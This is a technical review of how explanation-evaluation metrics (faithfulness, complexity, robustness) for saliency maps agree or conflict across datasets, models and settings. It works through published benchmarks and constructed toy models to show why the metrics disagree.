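Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate agree most consistently. They agreed on documents and on ImageNet with two different networks, and because they share a formula, there is good reason to expect them to agree elsewhere. Pixel deletion and region deletion are the next most consistent pair, particularly when the regions are small. If a new explanation method does well on both metrics in either pair, the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

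Papers that introduce explanation methods for vision transformers mostly evaluate them with Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, according to Stassin and colleagues. These two metrics share the same basic procedure, so good results on both are weak evidence that a method would also do well on Faithfulness Correlation.

The largest unresolved disagreement is whether deletion metrics and correlation metrics can replace each other. DocXEval suggests that they overlap heavily, while the studies on photographs give little support for dropping either. The DocXEval result comes from four transformer models that read documents, and the metrics that agreed all used the same feature groups and baselines. Someone evaluating explanations of an image classifier should therefore keep at least one metric of each kind, unless a test on their own model shows that the two produce the same ranking.

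## Do correlations between metrics hold across datasets, models and data types?

A correlation between two metrics is only useful if it holds for other datasets or models. Correlations that follow from how the metrics are calculated, such as the one between Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity, mostly hold. The evidence for faithfulness metrics is mixed, partly because two reasonable ways of combining datasets can produce very different correlations from the same scores.

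### Pooling can create or hide a correlation

A researcher with several datasets and models can pool all the scores and calculate one correlation, or calculate a correlation within each combination of dataset and model and average the results. The table shows invented scores from three metrics for four explanation methods, where higher is better.

| Metric | Combination 1, methods A–D | Combination 2, methods A–D |
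|---|---|---|
| U | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| V | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 |
| W | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

U and V have a Spearman correlation of 0 within each combination, but pooling all eight scores raises it to 0.76 because every method scores higher on both metrics in the second combination. U and W rank the methods identically within each combination, so their correlation is 1 there, but it falls to −0.52 when the scores are pooled.

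Someone choosing an explanation method usually already has a particular model and dataset, so metric correlations within a single model-dataset combination are a better guide to redundancy than correlations pooled across combinations. Pooled correlations also depend on differences between the combinations, such as one model being easier to explain than another.

A third option is to rank the methods within each combination and then pool the ranks. If every combination has the same number of methods and no ties, the correlation of the pooled ranks equals the average within-combination Spearman correlation, because the ranks have the same mean and spread in every combination. In the example, it is 0 for U and V and 1 for U and W. Saifullah and colleagues appear to have done this in DocXEval, so their correlations shouldn't have the problem shown in the table.

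### A new metric under both analyses

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well it can rebuild the model's predictions. The study used tabular data instead of images, and four explanation methods. Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) produce a curve for each feature, showing the feature's effect at each of its values. SHAP and LIME produce importance scores for one prediction at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged these scores within bins of each feature's values to get similar curves.

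The predictor simply adds up the curves:

$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$ and $\alpha_0$ is a constant that sets the average level. The metric is $R^2$, one minus the predictor's squared error as a share of the variance in the model's outputs, on data that the explanation method never saw. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a predictor worse than the model's average output scores below 0.

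In the four-feature model from the first section, the correct curves are straight lines with slopes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and they score 1. If the features are independent and equally variable, reversing the slopes lowers the score to 0.33, and keeping their order but shrinking them to a tenth of their size lowers it to 0.19. The metric is therefore sensitive to scale, like Infidelity. This affected LIME in the study. Its score rose from 0.54 to 0.76 when Selbæk and Hammer allowed a fitted weight for each curve.

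They compared the metric with five established ones on 13 datasets, four types of model and 20 random splits into training and test data. That makes 1,040 combinations, each with four methods to rank.

| Metric compared with the new one | Pooled Spearman | Average within combinations | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 | 0.422 to 0.481 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 | 0.403 to 0.463 |
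| Max-Sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 | −0.001 to 0.071 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 | −0.024 to 0.047 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 | −0.033 to 0.038 |

Infidelity changes the most. It is a squared error in the units of the model's output. Eight of the datasets are classification tasks, where the output is a probability and can't change by more than 1. The other five are regression tasks, where the output could change by far more. Unless the authors put the outputs on a common scale, pooling mixes these units with the quality of the explanations, which may be why it hides most of the correlation. (The value of 0.433 means agreement only if they reversed the sign of Infidelity first, as their interpretation implies.)

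Pooling has the opposite effect on the new metric's correlation with Faithfulness Correlation. Both metrics add up one contribution per feature, so both should give higher scores when the model's features hardly interact. Differences between models would then make the two scores rise and fall together, even if the metrics ranked different explanation methods first.

The pooled correlation with Complexity is tiny, although its p-value is below 10⁻⁸, and it disappears within combinations. The number of features is a likely cause of the pooled correlation. The highest possible entropy is 1.61 nats for the dataset with five features and 4.04 nats for the one with 57, so pooled entropy scores partly reflect how many features each dataset has.

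### The intervals are too narrow

With only four methods, the possible Spearman correlations are 0.2 apart, and correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.58. Averaging 1,040 such correlations, if they were independent, would give a 95% interval of about ±0.035, almost exactly as wide as the interval for Complexity. The published intervals therefore seem to treat all the combinations as independent.

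Correlations from the same dataset aren't independent, because its 20 splits share most of their training rows and the four types of model use the same data. Selbæk and Hammer note this and average the results to one value per dataset when they compare explanation methods. In the worst case, all 80 combinations of split and model from one dataset would give the same correlation, leaving 13 independent values. The interval for Faithfulness Correlation would then run from about 0.16 to 0.75, and the one for Complexity from about −0.35 to 0.36. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between these intervals and the published ones. The new metric's link with Faithfulness Correlation looks real either way, but its lack of a link with Complexity is much less certain than it appears from the table.

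### What a new metric adds to its family

Selbæk and Hammer argue that a new metric has to do more than reproduce an existing ranking. Their own metric appears almost unrelated to Infidelity in the pooled correlations, but in the within-combination correlations it looks like an ordinary faithfulness metric, which is what they conclude it is. It was also no better than Faithfulness Correlation at recognising explanations that they had deliberately damaged.

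Two metrics with a correlation of 0.45 can still rank methods quite differently. For example, if they rank four methods in the same order except that one metric moves the third-placed method to first, their Spearman correlation is 0.4. But a different ranking isn't necessarily a better one, so the argument depends on a second number, the share of the model's variance that the best sum of one-feature curves could reproduce.

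Faithfulness Correlation alone can't show whether an explanation that scores 0.5 is poor. If the best possible sum would also score 0.5, the explanation has captured everything it could, and the rest of the model's behaviour lies in interactions between features. The explanation is poor if the best possible sum would score 0.95.

Because it adds this diagnosis, the metric is worth keeping even though it correlates with an existing one. However, the second number is calculated from PDP curves, which are guaranteed to give the best possible sum only when the features are independent. On the real datasets, 48% of the results for the other three methods exceeded this supposed maximum, so the diagnosis is least reliable on the kind of data most people have.

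### How much LATEC's metrics disagree

Selbæk and Hammer's correlations come from tabular data, so we can infer little from them about saliency maps on images or 3D data. The broadest evidence for those is LATEC, by Klein and colleagues. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they measured the spread of each saliency method's ranks across the metrics in a family, then averaged it over the methods.

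Klein and colleagues concluded that dataset, architecture and data type have no substantial effect on how much the metrics disagree. On 3D volumes, the average spread was 3.1 to 3.6 rank places for faithfulness and 0.4 to 0.6 for complexity, whether they grouped the results by dataset or by architecture. The figures for images were similarly stable.

The raw spread is hard to compare across architectures, however, because LATEC ranks three more methods on transformers, and longer rankings allow larger differences in rank. When there are no ties, the spread has an exact relationship with the correlations between metrics:

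$$\overline{s^2}=\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{n^2-1}{12}\,(1-\bar\rho).$$

Here $\overline{s^2}$ is the variance of a method's ranks, averaged over methods, $k$ is the number of metrics, $n$ is the number of methods, and $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of metrics. The published figures are average standard deviations, and squaring them slightly understates the average variance. They therefore give an upper limit on $\bar\rho$:

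| Data | Architecture | Methods ranked | Faithfulness spread | Highest possible average Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes | 3D ResNet-18 | 14 | 3.07 | 0.36 |
| Volumes | 3D EfficientNet | 14 | 3.41 | 0.21 |
| Volumes | Simple3DFormer (transformer) | 17 | 3.61 | 0.40 |
| Point clouds | PointNet | 11 | 2.90 | 0.07 |
| Point clouds | DGCNN | 11 | 2.97 | 0.03 |
| Point clouds | Point cloud transformer | 14 | 3.55 | 0.15 |

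The transformers have the largest spread for each data type but also the highest limit on the average correlation. On point clouds, the faithfulness metrics are nearly uncorrelated on average, although their raw spread is lower than on volumes. So the level of disagreement probably depends on the data type, even though the raw spread doesn't show this.

### The Levene test and the role of the explanation method

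For every combination of dataset and architecture, Klein and colleagues used their Levene test, at a significance level of 10%, to compare the spread of each method's ranks with that of random ranks. They counted how often the method's spread was significantly smaller, then averaged the results across the three families of metrics, weighting each family by its number of metrics.

On images, Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP passed in a large majority of cases, while Occlusion, Input×Gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT passed in only about 27%. The complexity metrics inflate that 27% because they hardly ever disagree. They make up three of the 20 metrics, so they could account for 15 of the 27 percentage points. If so, the faithfulness and robustness tests passed only about 14% of the time, compared with about 10% for random ranks. For Occlusion, the faithfulness ranks never passed.

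A failed test doesn't prove that the metrics rank a method at random, because six or 11 ranks provide little statistical power. But the contrast between methods is large, and it supports Klein and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement depends more on the explanation method than on the dataset or architecture. The support would be stronger if they had broken down one statistic by both method and dataset, but they averaged over methods when comparing datasets and over datasets when comparing methods. Two datasets could therefore have the same average spread even if the metrics disagreed about Grad-CAM on the first and about Occlusion on the second.

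### Stable disagreement doesn't mean stable pairs

LATEC's spread figures measure how much the metrics in a family disagree overall. Someone who wants to drop a metric needs to know whether the *same pairs* of metrics agree on another dataset, and the spread can stay stable even if different pairs agree. In the invented example below, four metrics rank methods A to D on two datasets.

| Metric | Ranks of A–D on dataset 1 | Ranks of A–D on dataset 2 |
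|---|---|---|
| K | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| L | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| M | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| N | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Each method has the same spread of ranks on both datasets. Method A, for example, gets two first places and two last places on each. But K agrees with L on the first dataset and with M on the second. An evaluator who dropped L after seeing the first dataset would lose a metric that gives the opposite ranking to K on the second.

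LATEC's published rankings show some signs that the correlation between two metrics can change with data type. Pixel Flipping and Deletion rank methods fairly similarly on both volumes (Kendall's tau of 0.85) and point clouds (0.63), but Insertion and Deletion agree less on volumes (0.12) than on point clouds (0.52). With 17 and 14 methods respectively, a gap of this size could be chance. The rankings also combine several datasets and architectures, which can distort the correlations.

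Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation rank all 17 methods identically on volumes, but on point clouds the tau between the first two is only 0.08. The perfect agreement is suspicious because the shared ranking mostly follows the order in which Klein and colleagues list the methods. For example, LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM come third to eighth in that order. Many tied or undefined scores would produce this pattern, so the result is poor evidence that the three metrics are redundant on volumes.

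### Changing the network, the dataset or the task

Stassin and colleagues tested particular pairs more directly by changing the network while keeping the dataset, then changing the dataset while keeping the architecture. The correlation between Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate was significant for both networks on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, while the correlation between Pixel Flipping and Selectivity was significant only on CIFAR-10.

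The correlation between the two randomisation metrics followed a similar pattern, with a tau of 0.76 for both networks on ImageNet and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. In these examples, changing the dataset affected the correlation more than changing the network did.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with LATEC, because the two studies measure different things. The total disagreement within a family can stay level while the correlations between individual pairs change. The changes that Stassin and colleagues found may be smaller than they look, since with only 12 methods a correlation can lose significance without falling much. The smaller images in CIFAR-10 may also explain some of the change.

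Saifullah and colleagues found largely consistent correlations across the three tasks in DocXEval, which suggests some stability. Of the 32 combinations of dataset and model, 12 are for document classification, 16 for word labelling and four for question answering, which has only one dataset. The correlations may also hold for other document transformers, but these results provide little information about image classifiers.

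### Testing transfer to a new dataset

A better test would set aside one dataset at a time:

1. Remove one dataset, along with the results of every model on it.
2. Calculate tau for each pair of metrics within each remaining combination. Average over the models for each dataset, and then over the datasets.
3. List the pairs that pass the chosen threshold for redundancy, such as 0.9.
4. Calculate tau for those pairs on the dataset that was set aside, and check whether the two metrics also pick the same best method.
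5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and report the lowest held-out tau for each pair as well as the average.

When a dataset is held out for testing, the results from all models on that dataset must be held out together. Otherwise the evaluator would choose redundant pairs of metrics using some results from the test dataset.

Suppose a pair of metrics has a tau of 0.95 on seven datasets and 0.40 on an eighth. When any of the seven is set aside, the remaining datasets average about 0.87, and the pair doesn't pass as redundant. It passes only when the eighth is set aside, because the other seven average 0.95, and that result is wrong for the eighth dataset.

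Saifullah and colleagues published average scores for every combination of metric, method, model and dataset, so anyone could run this test on DocXEval. LATEC's scores are also public, but they cover only 50 inputs per combination, and the extra noise would lower the held-out correlations. Selbæk and Hammer's study has more datasets than either, but it compares only four methods, which is too few for this test because a single discordant pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

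The held-out data also has to differ from the rest in the way the evaluator expects new data to differ. Removing one set of receipts from DocXEval tests transfer to other documents. Testing transfer to a new task would mean removing all the datasets for that task at once, and testing transfer to a new data type in LATEC would mean removing all the datasets of that type. Less visible differences, such as whether features depend on one another, can matter too. Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are dependent, but lost on all five artificial datasets with independent features.

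## Why do metrics of the same property rank explanations differently?

Metrics of the same property rank explanations differently for three main reasons. They can test different claims about the model or use different settings (such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel), and some closely resemble one of the explanation methods they score. Thresholds and noise levels cause similar disagreements among complexity and robustness metrics, but most research on the causes of disagreement concerns faithfulness.

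### The three parts of a faithfulness metric

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric into three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good response to each altered input. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\big],$$

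where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicted. Each comparison $\omega$ comes from the distribution $\nu$, $\ell$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. Higher values mean greater faithfulness, so metrics where lower is better enter with their sign reversed.

A metric's formula can use the saliency map to choose the perturbations or to assess their effects. Infidelity chooses perturbations at random, independently of the map, and uses the map to predict how much each one will change the model's output. Its assessment is the negative squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. AOPC uses the order of the map's importance scores, but not their sizes, to decide which pixels to remove first. Its assessment is the drop in the model's score.

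Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | random perturbations | minus the squared error of the predicted change | mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness Correlation | random subsets replaced, all of one size | drop in score, paired with the subset's total importance | Pearson correlation |
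| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | drop in score | mean |
| Dependence | AOPC | top features removed, for several set sizes | drop in score | mean |
| Dependence | PGI | noise added to the top features | absolute change in score | mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | only the selected features kept | score that remains, minus the original | mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | top features restored to a blurred image | score | mean |
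| Retained support and invariance | PGU | noise added to all but the top features | minus the absolute change in score | mean |

PGI and PGU are the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features. Correspondence metrics test whether the importance scores predict or track changes in the output. Dependence metrics test whether disturbing the important features changes the output. The last group tests whether the important features are enough to support the prediction, or whether disturbing the other features leaves the prediction unchanged.

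Writing the metrics this way shows exactly how any two of them differ. Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons. PGI uses the absolute change in the model's score, whereas AOPC uses the signed drop. If altering the top feature raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, the change counts as +0.2 under PGI and −0.2 under AOPC.

The groups are a poor guide to which metrics will correlate. In the DocXEval benchmark, Faithfulness Correlation agreed strongly with AOPC, from a different group, but not at all with Infidelity, from the same group. Two metrics can test the same kind of claim and still rank explanations differently because only one is sensitive to the saliency map's scale.

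### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. The definition doesn't depend on how often the metrics conflict, so rank-non-equivalent metrics can still be redundant in practice. For example, Sparseness and Complexity can rank two maps in opposite orders, yet their Kendall's tau across explanation methods was as high as 1.0.

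To prove that no two of Infidelity, Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all four are on. They scored three saliency maps, using each map's top two features for Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
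|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different map first. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, but ranks last on the other two metrics. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's output by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce only 1 point. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are present and almost none without them, so no single number per feature can represent both effects.

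### When a feature is enough but not necessary

The simplest conflict of this kind requires only two features. Suppose one model outputs 1 if either feature is present (an OR), and another outputs 1 only if both are (an AND). Suppose also that the input contains both features and the explanation names only one of them.

| Model | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
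|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, perfect | 0, worst possible |
| AND | 1, worst possible | 1, perfect |

In the OR model, the named feature alone is enough for the prediction, but removing it changes nothing because the other feature is also enough. In the AND model, removing the named feature changes the prediction, but keeping only that feature isn't enough to preserve it. Photographs probably contain a lot of OR-like structure, since neighbouring pixels often carry the same information.

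To get a strict reversal, put both parts in one model:

$$f(x)=(x_1\text{ OR }x_2)+(x_3\text{ AND }x_4).$$

With all four features present, the output is 2. An explanation that names only $x_1$ has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0. One that names only $x_3$ has a sufficiency of 2 and a comprehensiveness of 1. The first explanation ranks higher on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, and the second ranks higher on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better.

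Insertion and Deletion also conflict on this model, even when both curves run to the end:

| Order of importance | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first order is the best possible for Insertion and the worst possible for Deletion, and the second order is the reverse. An order scores well on Insertion if it quickly satisfies both the OR and the AND, which requires adding one feature from the OR and both from the AND. It scores well on Deletion if it quickly makes both false, which requires removing one feature from the AND and both from the OR.

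### When the order is right but the values are wrong

Metrics can conflict even when no features interact. In the additive model from the first section, $f(x)=4x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$, the true effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The map $(16,3,2,1)$ puts the features in the right order but assigns the first one four times its true effect.

| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) |
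|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |
| (16, 3, 2, 1) | 3.75 | 0.84 | 36 |
| (4, 3, 1.4, 1.6) | 4.00 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

Deletion uses only the order of the features, so exaggerating the first score doesn't affect it. The exaggeration does lower the correlation with the true effects from 1 to about 0.84, whether the evaluator removes features singly or in pairs. The third map has nearly correct values but swaps the two least important features, so it beats the second map on both metrics that use the values and loses to it on Deletion.

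How serious the exaggeration is depends on how people use the map. It doesn't mislead someone who only wants to know which feature matters most, but someone viewing the map as a heatmap would see one bright spot and wrongly conclude that the other three features hardly matter.

### The baseline value changes the question

Changing a metric's settings can reverse its ranking of explanations even when its formula stays the same. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ from two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.9$, so the output is 1.9. Saliency map P ranks $x_1$ first, and map Q ranks $x_2$ first.

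| Baseline value | Outputs when deleting in P's order | Outputs when deleting in Q's order | Better map on Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 1.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.9, 1.0, 0 | P |
| white | 1.9, 2.9, 3 | 1.9, 2.0, 3 | Q |

One baseline value gives each pixel's contribution compared with black, and the other gives its contribution compared with white. A nearly white pixel contributes a lot compared with black and almost nothing compared with white. Neither result is an error, since the model is linear and well behaved on both black and white pixels.

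Stassin and colleagues measured how much a metric's ranking depends on the baseline value, which replaces the removed pixels. They scored 12 explanation methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 using four baselines: black, white, a random value for each pixel, and a value drawn between the minimum and maximum of the image or patch. For each faithfulness metric, they then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings it produced under different baselines. Only Selectivity's tau stayed above 0.85 throughout. The tau for Pixel Flipping and the percentage version of Monotonicity sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that changing the baseline reversed the order of about 40% of the pairs of methods.

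Some pairs of different metrics agreed more than that in the same study. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate, for example, had a tau of 0.82 on this network when both used black. A low correlation between two metrics can therefore come entirely from their settings.

### Conflicting evidence on baseline values

By contrast, Gevaert and colleagues found that versions of the same metric generally correlated well, whether they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, random values or a blurred copy of the surroundings. They recommend choosing one sensible replacement and sticking to it, whereas Stassin and colleagues recommend testing several.

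Part of the gap comes from the choice of correlation coefficient. Gevaert and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet, which correspond to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.38 to 0.75 if the scores are approximately normal. None of the converted values would pass the 0.9 threshold for redundancy. But for Deletion alone they are about 0.55 to 0.68, still far above the lowest results that Stassin and colleagues found for Pixel Flipping, which is essentially the same metric.

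The amount of the image removed probably explains little. Gevaert and colleagues capped Deletion at 15% of the pixels, while Stassin and colleagues continued until the whole image was gone, and the replacement colour should matter more when it fills most of the picture. But in the study by Gevaert and colleagues, IROF, which deletes segments until none are left, correlated with itself across replacement colours at 0.76 to 0.92, about the same as the capped Deletion metric at 0.75 to 0.87.

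A better explanation is that Gevaert and colleagues calculated image-level correlations, while Stassin and colleagues calculated method-level correlations. Differences between images can raise image-level correlations without helping anyone choose a method.

In an earlier experiment, Tomsett and colleagues measured both agreement across images and the ranking of methods, using the same maps and the same network. Across images, AOPC with average-colour replacement and AOPC with random colours had Spearman correlations of 0.58 to 0.77 for the four real explanation methods. But gradient times input ranked first with the average colour, while SHAP ranked first with random colours. Metrics can therefore agree fairly well across images and still favour different methods, although a swap among four methods is a much milder disagreement than a tau below 0.2.

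They also suggest why the colour affects some methods more than others. Painting the pixels along an edge in the average colour lowers the contrast but leaves the edge visible, while random colours break it up. Removing the top pixels of maps that highlight edges therefore did more damage with random colours, and those maps scored better.

The dummy methods may account for much of the remaining disagreement. If a new baseline value moved Stassin and colleagues' three dummies from the last three places to the first three and changed nothing else, tau would fall from 1 to 0.18. Such a shift is plausible because the random map ranked well under Pixel Flipping on ResNet-50. Gevaert and colleagues left their random map out of the correlations.

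The studies also used different sets of baseline values. Black and white are opposite extremes, whereas an average colour and a blur are both fairly mild, and those two gave some of the highest correlations in the study by Gevaert and colleagues. Until someone separates these factors, it is safer to try several baseline values when comparing explanation methods, because that is where Stassin and colleagues found the instability.

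### Patch size and the order of removal

Selectivity may be stable because it removes pixels in patches. It removes about as many pixels per step as Pixel Flipping, so the two metrics differ mainly in where those pixels are. A solid square hides what is beneath it whatever colour the square is, whereas scattered dots leave shapes visible and add a speckled texture that depends on the dots' colour.

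That explanation is plausible but unproven. Stassin and colleagues left the effect of patch size to future work. Gevaert and colleagues made three comparisons between Deletion and IROF, which also removes whole regions. IROF was only slightly less sensitive to the replacement than Deletion in two of them, and more sensitive in the third.

The order of removal had a larger effect in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, deep Taylor decomposition and the Sobel edge filter, a dummy method, took the top two places, while SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

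This reversal seems to have two causes. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas in the average colour removes little that the network needs. These methods therefore do well when a metric removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, whether or not they reflect how the network works.

The other cause is negative scores. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative importance to pixels that count against the prediction, so "least relevant first" removes the most negative pixels instead of the ones closest to zero. This should raise the output, but the network already gave 59% of the test images a probability above 0.99. For those images the output had almost no room to rise, and any accidental damage to the image could only lower it. On the 1,600 images where the probability was 0.8 or less, both methods scored better than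 a random order, so whether a method passed could depend on how confident the network was.

An evaluator could instead sort by absolute value, putting the pixels nearest zero first. This would test whether the pixels scored as unimportant really are unimportant, rather than whether negative pixels count against the prediction.

### Settings and formulas vary together in LATEC

Most comparisons of metrics change several of these settings at once. Klein and colleagues used the following on ImageNet in the LATEC benchmark:

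| Metric | Replacement | Amount changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | black | 224 pixels |
| Region Perturbation | uniform | one 14 × 14 patch, for 10 patches |
| Insertion | starts from a blurred image | 50 pixels |
| IROF | mean colour | one segment |
| Monotonicity Correlation | uniform | 3,136 pixels |

Ten patches cover only about 4% of the image, so Region Perturbation depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas IROF continues until the whole image is removed. If the two metrics disagree about a method, the cause could be the formula, the colour, the size of the regions or the stopping point. Klein and colleagues also adjusted settings for each dataset when a metric's scores hardly separated the methods, which they acknowledge may contribute to the disagreement.

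LATEC therefore shows realistically how much metrics disagree as people use them, but it is weak evidence that the metrics measure different properties. A cleaner experiment would give every metric the same features to remove, the same replacement for them and the same stopping point. DocXEval came closer to this, and its metrics agreed more.

### Images unlike the training data

Blacking out thousands of scattered pixels produces an image very different from those the classifier was trained on. The classifier's output on such an image may be arbitrary, so a drop in its score could mean that the removed pixels mattered or only that the classifier handles such images poorly. Two metrics that alter images in different ways can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

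The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a dog and the evaluator paints them grey, the image now contains a grey dog silhouette. A classifier that recognises the silhouette will keep its accuracy, so the map will score worse because it was precise.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which proposed ROAD, tested whether masks carry this kind of information by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks show where pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. When the removed pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, the masks held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did.

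ROAD's noisy imputation is meant to make the mask hard to recover from the image. It leaves no flat patch of colour that would reveal the mask's outline, and it adds noise because a perfectly smooth fill would also be recognisable.

The experiment is strongest as a criticism of ROAR, because retraining lets the model learn the silhouettes. It shows that the silhouettes contain information, but an ordinary classifier that has never seen a masked image may not use it. For metrics such as Deletion, which don't retrain the model, arbitrary outputs are probably the bigger problem.

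Klein and colleagues think this correction explains why ROAD ranks methods so differently from Pixel Flipping and Deletion in LATEC. They make a similar argument about Monotonicity Correlation, which uses uncertainty where the older correlation metrics use the output. Repairing a flaw could weaken a correlation, but it is harder to see why it would make the correlation negative, as it was in LATEC, unless the flaw determined most of the older metrics' rankings.

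### Metrics that resemble the method they judge

Occlusion produces a saliency map by sliding a square patch across the image, replacing the pixels underneath with a baseline value and recording the drop in the output. The Region Perturbation metric also replaces squares and records the drop. If both use the same square size, positions and baseline value, the metric repeats the calculation that produced the map.

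Klein and colleagues found that Occlusion ranked high on Region Perturbation but low on Pixel Flipping, Insertion and Deletion, which change the image in much finer steps. Occlusion kept its advantage on Region Perturbation even when its patches were a different size from the metric's. They see this difference in step size as a major reason why the faithfulness metrics rank Occlusion so differently. Occlusion gives one score to a whole region, so its maps provide little information about which individual pixels to remove first.

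When Occlusion and Region Perturbation use matching squares, Occlusion is guaranteed the best score on the first step of Region Perturbation, because it ranks first the square whose removal lowers the output most. Later steps have no such guarantee, since removing some squares can change the effect of others. A test that stops after ten squares gives the early steps a lot of weight.

The Faithfulness Estimate measures the correlation between an explanation's scores and the drops in the model's output when features are replaced with a baseline value. Occlusion uses these same drops as its scores. If it also uses the same features and baseline value as the metric, its correlation is 1, the highest possible score, on every model where the drops vary.

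A perfect score can be misleading, as the OR-and-AND model shows. Occlusion gives the map $(0,0,1,1)$ for this model because removing either OR feature alone doesn't change the output. The map's Faithfulness Estimate is 1, even though removing both OR features together would halve the output.

Klein and colleagues call this a bias, which is fair if the metric is supposed to measure faithfulness in general. Under a narrower reading, the score is legitimate, because Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region and the metric checks that measurement. The score becomes misleading when people use it to argue that Occlusion is better than a method designed to measure something else, because the choice of metric largely determined the result.

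### Can one map satisfy every metric?

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve the disagreement by finding a saliency map that is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of the metrics use the values of the saliency scores: Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate, Infidelity and Monotonicity Correlation. The other six use only the order of the scores: Deletion, Insertion, Region Perturbation, IROF and two metrics that remove features until the prediction changes.

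The paper rewrites all four value-based metrics as a correlation between the total importance of a set of features and the effect of removing that set. The metrics differ only in which sets they remove. The paper also proves that if a map maximises this correlation for *every* collection of sets, its order is also optimal for the six order-based metrics.

Rewriting Infidelity as a correlation removes some of the disagreement by definition, because a correlation ignores the scale of the map and the original metric doesn't. Shanklin and colleagues rule out this kind of change by requiring each rewritten metric to rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original.

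A larger difficulty is the "if" in the theorem. According to the proof, such a map must give a higher total score to any set of features whose removal has a larger effect. No map can do this for the OR-and-AND model:

1. Removing $x_4$ lowers the output by 1, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 0. So $x_4$ needs a higher score than $x_2$.
2. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ lowers the output by 2, and removing $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ lowers it by 1. The two sets share $x_1$ and $x_3$, so $x_2$ needs a higher score than $x_4$.

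The requirements contradict each other. The theorem is true but doesn't apply to this model, and its conclusion doesn't hold here either, because in the earlier table the best order for Insertion is the worst for Deletion. Deep networks have many interactions, so most of them probably have no ideal map. An optimal compromise may still exist, but finding one requires deciding how much each metric should count.

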